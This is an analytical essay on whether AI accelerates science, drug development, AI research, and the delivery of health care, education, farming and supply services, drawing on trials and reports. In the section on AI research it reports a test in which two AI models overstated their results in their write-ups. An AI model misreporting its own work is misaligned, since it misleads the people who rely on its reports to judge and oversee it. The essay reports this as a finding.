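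It isn't clear how much credit Claude deserves. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the finding essentially the same as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, and said the team had shared that work with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of copying it deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not learn from users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If both accounts are accurate, two groups found the same thing independently, which is common in science. In that case, AI was fast, but the world would soon have had the discovery without it.

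There has been more time to test drugs designed with AI. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, rather than the usual several years.

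Human trials then took about three years to produce the first evidence that the drug might work. A trial of 71 patients in China was published in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but only 18 people took that dose, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

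Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that the pill had beaten a placebo in two large final-stage trials. Chemists found it by screening huge numbers of possible molecules, partly with machine learning but largely with physics-based simulations, so it counts as an AI-designed drug only under a broad definition.

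In a 2024 paper, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the results of human trials of AI-discovered molecules. Of the 24 molecules that had finished the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the 10 that had finished the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, 4 had succeeded, about the usual rate. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at choosing which proteins to target.

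Faster design alone does little to speed up drug development, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, five of them before the first human trial. If AI halves those five years, the total falls to 9.5 years, and development is about 1.3 times as fast. If AI eliminates them, the total falls to seven years, and development is 1.7 times as fast.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman argues that AI mostly helps biomedical researchers with tasks that weren't holding them up, such as searching the literature and analysing data. His examples of what does hold them up include grants, which take 12 to 18 months to obtain. But a funder could decide within a week if it wanted to.

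### AI research itself

AI companies have measured their own research more closely than anyone has measured biology. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without any human help. The estimates are:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

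The average hides large differences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A project that needed one task of each kind, with nobody to help, would succeed about

0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 20 per cent

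of the time. The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so AI is not doing 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

A task that an agent finishes isn't necessarily one that speeds up the whole company. The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

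- METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.
- Scores on an index that combines many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times.
- METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That claim is important for anyone who uses Jones's model, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards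 Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

Making models improve twice as fast takes much more than making researchers twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods in turn takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, researchers have to work

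2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times

as fast. Cotra thinks the figure is now around ten, because the easiest improvements have gone. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Cotra's calculation assumes that θ is 0. If θ were −1, infinitely fast thinking with the same number of experiments could at most double the rate at which researchers find better methods, as in the example of a field with two tasks. A speed-up of two to three times would be at or above that limit. So if METR's estimate is right, either bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than Jones assumes for a typical field, or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

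Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that Anthropic probably did run more. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a good reason to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that goes into training models, but experiments are a separate use of it. Tadepalli uses the formula

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

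Suppose a company's research labour and computing power have both quadrupled. Progress is then four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. On this account, AI's work explains less than half of the acceleration, and the rest depends on how many chips the company can get.

This does not mean that AI can do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a new training method. The researchers chose a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its own previous mistakes, and gave the same problem to models that had never seen the paper. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2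 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

This result concerns a single method, and few human researchers would have invented it on request either. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. It seems that AI has made researchers much faster at carrying out ideas, while people still supply most of the best ones. In Jones's terms, choosing what to try is a human task that AI has not taken over.

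As the model predicts, mathematics has changed most, AI research has become roughly twice as fast, and nobody has shown a comparable speed-up in new medicines. But only the figure for AI research is a measured rate. The evidence for mathematics is a list of spectacular results, and medicines that AI helped discover this year could not have reached patients yet, even if AI had made discovery ten times as fast.

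### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks too

People who expect faster progress object that AI may speed up the slow tasks as well. One reader of Kording's essay suggested that robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, not by poor hardware. If so, better AI will soon bring better robots, which could run laboratories day and night. In Jones's model, a robot that does a technician's job counts as a machine taking over a human task, which is what raises the limit from 4 times to 225 times. Much of the disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do physical work, which the model can't predict.

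New machines can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the field's important tasks.

Simulation could replace some experiments. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory, and AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But its developers trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had already found by experiment. Nobody has comparable data on what happens in a whole human body over ten years of treatment, and collecting it would take at least ten years.

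Better choices about what to test may help sooner. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually reaches the market. If AI could raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, without any robots or simulations. The model leaves this out because it treats thinking and experimenting as separate tasks, with no way for better thinking to make each experiment more useful. Trials of more effective drugs also need fewer patients. The number needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many.

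Trials can also go faster for reasons that have little to do with technology. In March 2020, British researchers started the RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 in hospitals across the country, with very simple paperwork. About 100 days later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. They could move this quickly because COVID-19 was common and the outcome was clear within 28 days, two advantages that a trial to prevent Alzheimer's disease doesn't have.

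Measuring θ for machines would settle the argument. Jones suggests listing all the tasks that lead to a particular result, comparing people and AI on each one, and then varying how much of each input a team gets. A version of the first two steps exists for AI research. PaperBench, a test from 2025, breaks reproducing 20 papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately.

In biology, a funder could randomly assign similar laboratories to four groups. One would get much more AI, one much more experimental capacity, such as robots and technicians, one both, and one neither. The increases would have to be large. If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the AI alone would make a laboratory 1.33 times as fast if θ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast if θ is 0, a difference too small for any realistic study to detect. With ten times as much AI, the figures would be 1.8 and 3.2. The researchers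 would also have to count results that other laboratories could reproduce, rather than papers, because that much AI would certainly increase the number of papers.

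## How well AI helps to deliver what is already known

The World Bank hopes for almost as much from AI in delivering known solutions as Amodei does in biology. According to its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The evidence from trials is thin. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a search of more than 280,000 papers for tests of AI in frontline health care in poor settings. Only 17 measured AI's effect on patients' health or on the amount, quality or cost of care.

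### Clinics

The best-studied case is in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a company with clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers an assistant called AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model. It reads an officer's notes during the visit and, if the diagnosis or treatment looks wrong, shows an alert that the officer can ignore.

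*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI assistant. Clinical officers who had the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not clearly more likely to say they felt better. Reviewers judged the errors from the officers' notes, which the assistant also improves, so care given with the assistant may have looked better than it was.

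*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the randomised trial that followed. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences in the mix of clinics where the two groups of officers worked, the researchers estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show that patients did better with the assistant.

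Officers with the assistant wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their treatment plans appropriate. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15. The model was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, and Penda already audited its officers' work. A newer model in a worse-run clinic might achieve more.

The trial could also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool led one officer to find signs of a heart defect in a baby, "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed it. But a baby with an undiagnosed heart defect may seem no worse two weeks later, so missing a case like this might not count as a treatment failure.

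AI has done better at reading medical images, a whole task that often nobody is available to do. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people. According to the World Bank, clinics in Bangladesh that used AI to look for diabetic eye disease screened 39.5 per cent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded the image than when they had to wait for a person to do it.

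Whether AI screening for tuberculosis is worth the money depends on where it is used. In clinics in the Indian state of Maharashtra, AI detected tuberculosis on chest X-rays more accurately and at lower cost than radiologists did. At lung health camps in Nigeria, adding AI-assisted X-rays to symptom checks found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. X-ray machines and software licences made up much of the expense. AI screening therefore makes most sense where patients are already getting X-rays.

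### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI make some decisions that only doctors could make before. In December 2025 it began a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. About 190 common drugs are eligible, but not painkillers, injections or drugs for attention deficit disorder, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A renewal costs $4. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone, and then check a random sample of about 10 per cent.

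These checks can catch a system that makes frequent mistakes, but not rare ones. If doctors find no dangerous error in *n* cases, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 250 renewals that is

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2 per cent.

A 1 per cent error rate might be tolerable when AI refills prescriptions for a skin cream, but not for a blood thinner. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

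Utah will judge its Doctronic pilot, in which AI renews prescriptions, partly by whether patients keep taking their drugs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. That is the right measure of execution, because a blood pressure pill can't help someone who has run out of it. But patients who choose to renew through AI may be more conscientious than those who don't, so the state would need to compare them with similarly conscientious patients who renew in other ways.

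### Schools

Two randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors, and the one in Sierra Leone found much larger gains. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes that trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built two lessons a week around Google's AI tutor, with students sharing a device in pairs. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

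Stronger students gained most. For each standard deviation by which a student started above or below average, the effect rose or fell by about 0.2. A student who started one standard deviation behind therefore gained only about

0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06.

Google tested its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. Google's researchers say the tutor was not a technological fix, since teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions.

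In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor one click away. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, at about $15 per student. Students gain about as much from Khan Academy without the AI. Nearly everyone tried the tutor, but students sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. LA School Report noted another study in which students were expected to use an AI tutor for an hour a week, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

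Unrestricted access to AI can even harm learning. The World Bank describes an earlier experiment in Türkiye in which students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm.

The results from Sierra Leone and Tennessee conflict less than they seem. The plausible range for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee figures. The comparison groups also differed, because many students in Tennessee already had small-group teaching and other mathematics software. The World Bank puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations, based on six studies. The best human tutoring achieves 0.3 or more but often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, so even a small gain for $15 is good value, whether or not the AI part of the software causes it.

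### Farms

Indian farmers who plant before the monsoon has properly set in can lose the crop to a dry spell. In 2025 India's government texted 38 million farmers forecasts of when the rains would start. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, who made the forecasts, explain their method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026).

The researchers started from what a sensible farmer would already expect. Based on past records alone, the rains in one region have a 9 per cent chance of starting in the week after 26 June, because in most years they have started by then. A farmer who can see that they haven't started should put the chance at 42 per cent. At longer range, the AI weather models alone could not reliably beat this reasoning, so sending out their raw forecasts might have left some farmers worse informed. The researchers blended two AI models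 with the farmer's expectations. The blended forecast was more accurate than either the models or the expectations alone, and it correctly predicted an unusual pause in the 2025 monsoon.

Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they changed their planting decisions, though some would have done so anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a fairer test, in which the state of Odisha chose at random which areas would also get the forecast in a voice call. Because farmers in every area got the forecast by text message, the experiment measures the added effect of a call, not the effect of the forecast itself.

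The best evidence on income comes from a trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana, which tested an earlier forecast made by a German institute. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted 22 per cent less land, while those who learned that they would come earlier planted 21 per cent more. Households with the forecast spent 7 per cent more on food per person. Effects on profits were uncertain, partly because floods hit the area.

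Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvest is a poor test of a forecast. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed and then gets good rain will harvest less than a neighbour who risked ordinary seed, but may still have chosen well. They would instead check whether farmers change their decisions. That can show whether farmers find a forecast useful, but a government choosing between forecasts and irrigation also needs to know how much better off the forecasts make farmers. Learning that would take several seasons.

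### Supplies and physical work

The most direct evidence that AI can raise coverage comes from Sierra Leone. Chung, Rostami and colleagues worked with the government on a system for dividing scarce medicines among 1,040 health facilities (*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, 2022). Past records understate the need at clinics that ran out of a drug. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the system corrects for this with population figures.

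The researchers also trained the system to give the most weight to errors that leave patients without medicine. Suppose it overestimates need by 50 doses at a clinic with a full storeroom and underestimates need by 50 at one that is about to run out. Ordinary training would penalise the two errors equally, although only the second does much harm. According to the World Bank, the system increased access to essential medicines by 19 per cent. If half of patients had been getting what they needed, that would raise the share to about 60 per cent with the same amount of medicine.

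Someone still has to drive the boxes to the clinic and give the injections, and robots still do little work of this kind. Small failures add up when nobody is there to put them right. Suppose a robot succeeds at 96 per cent of single actions, such as picking up a box. If a job took 20 such actions in a row, the robot would finish it without help only

0.96²⁰ ≈ 44 per cent

of the time. According to the World Bank, jobs that rely heavily on thinking are more open to generative AI than jobs made up of routine manual tasks. The broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect still lacks hands for much of the work of execution.

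### Which obstacles AI has eased

| Obstacle | Has AI eased it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise | Yes, for some tasks | Eye screening in Bangladesh |
| Paperwork | Yes | 5.8 million automatic tax assessments in South Africa |
| Forecasting | Yes | Monsoon forecasts in India |
| Logistics | In planning, not yet in transport | Medicines in Sierra Leone |
| Physical labour | Very little so far | Giving injections |
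| Money | Very little | Unpaid property tax in France |
| Conflict | No | Government services in Ukraine |
| Corruption | No | Audits in Brazil |
| Refusal | Only where people lacked information | Vaccine chatbots |

Most of the examples in the lower half of the table come from the World Bank. French tax officials used AI to spot undeclared swimming pools and other building work in aerial photographs, which brought in about €40 million in two years. AI can therefore raise money for a government that already has the power to collect it. But that €40 million is small next to the $1.5 billion in foreign aid that HIV programmes lost in a single year.

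During the war with Russia, Ukraine moved more than 100 state registries to foreign data centres, and its services kept running while missiles destroyed buildings. The move used ordinary computing rather than AI, and it protected records but not clinics. In Brazil, researchers trained a model to predict which local governments were most likely to be corrupt, but nobody has yet used it for enforcement, and its predictions would be of little use if the people who could investigate those governments were unwilling to do so.

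AI may help overcome some kinds of refusal but not others. Chatbots that answer questions about vaccines can significantly increase the number of people who get vaccinated, so some people who seem to be refusing are only unsure. Persuading a government to fund a clinic for people it dislikes is a very different task.

AI has a poor record of predicting who needs help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used phone records and satellite images to decide who should get emergency cash. In a 2022 paper, Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this method missed 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than choosing by area would have. A similar method in Bangladesh found only 32 per cent of the poorest households, compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary survey of what people own and 21 per cent for picking names at random. Some poor households had no phone of their own, and for the rest, phone use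 was only weakly related to how poor they were.

### Why better advice often changes so little

Several more steps must follow before advice helps anyone, and the Kenyan trial recorded many of them. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert. They judged about 92 per cent of the alerts safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent.

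Somebody then has to act on the diagnosis. Officers with the assistant assessed patients for diabetes and classed half of them as at risk, but tested only 5 per cent of that half. They diagnosed high blood pressure in 132 new patients, of whom 23 started treatment. A better model would have done little for the other 109, because they already had the right diagnosis.

Most of Penda's patients were also going to recover anyway. Treatment failed for about 20 in every 1,000. Even if mistakes had caused every one of those failures, preventing 13 per cent of mistakes would have saved only

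20 × 0.13 = 2.6

patients per 1,000. To detect a difference that small, researchers would need roughly 87,000 patients, about nine times as many as they enrolled. The trial therefore can't rule out that the assistant did nearly all the good it could have done in those clinics. Agweyu and colleagues themselves estimate that a trial of rarer events, such as deaths, might need more than 100,000.

Advice can also fail at the start, when people have to ask for it. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a study in which Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British people descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who talked to the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Some left out important details,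 and others did not recognise the right answer when they got it. The students in Tennessee had much the same trouble, because the tutor couldn't explain mistakes they never asked about.

These are partly design faults, which can be fixed. Khan Academy has since made its tutor start automatically during practice. In Sierra Leone, where teachers decided when to use the tutor, 69 per cent of students put in the full 12 hours. But better design helps only people who come to a clinic or a classroom. In poorer countries, about 60 per cent of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached the health system. An assistant for clinicians cannot help the other 40 per cent.

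### A trial at national scale

A government could test whether AI raises national coverage of a proven remedy, such as oral rehydration salts, by randomly assigning its districts to three groups. The first would get AI for planning supplies, advising health workers and answering parents' questions. The second would get as much money as the AI cost, to spend on extra staff and training, and the third would carry on as usual. Without the second group, the government could not tell whether AI or the extra money had made the difference.

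The government's own staff would have to run the programme, because schemes that work when a charity runs them can fail when a ministry does, as Kenya's contract-teacher scheme did. Surveyors would visit homes rather than clinics, so that they also counted children who never reach the health service, and would ask how the family had treated any child with recent diarrhoea.

Suppose coverage starts at 40 per cent, surveyors find 30 such children in each district, and children in the same district are moderately alike. The trial would then need about 32 districts in each group to detect a rise to 50 per cent, or about 130 to detect a rise to 45 per cent. The larger trial is still possible in a country the size of Nigeria, which has 774 local government areas. The trial should run for at least three years, because health workers may try a new tool for a few months and then stop using it.

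If coverage rose more in the AI districts than in those with extra staff, that would show that AI helps with execution more than extra staff do. If it rose only where the health service was already well run, AI would complement good government but not replace it. Such a trial need not cost much more than the programme itself. Odisha chose areas by lottery because its phone system could not call every farmer at once. Most governments that introduce AI will also have to start in some areas before others, and could choose them the same way.
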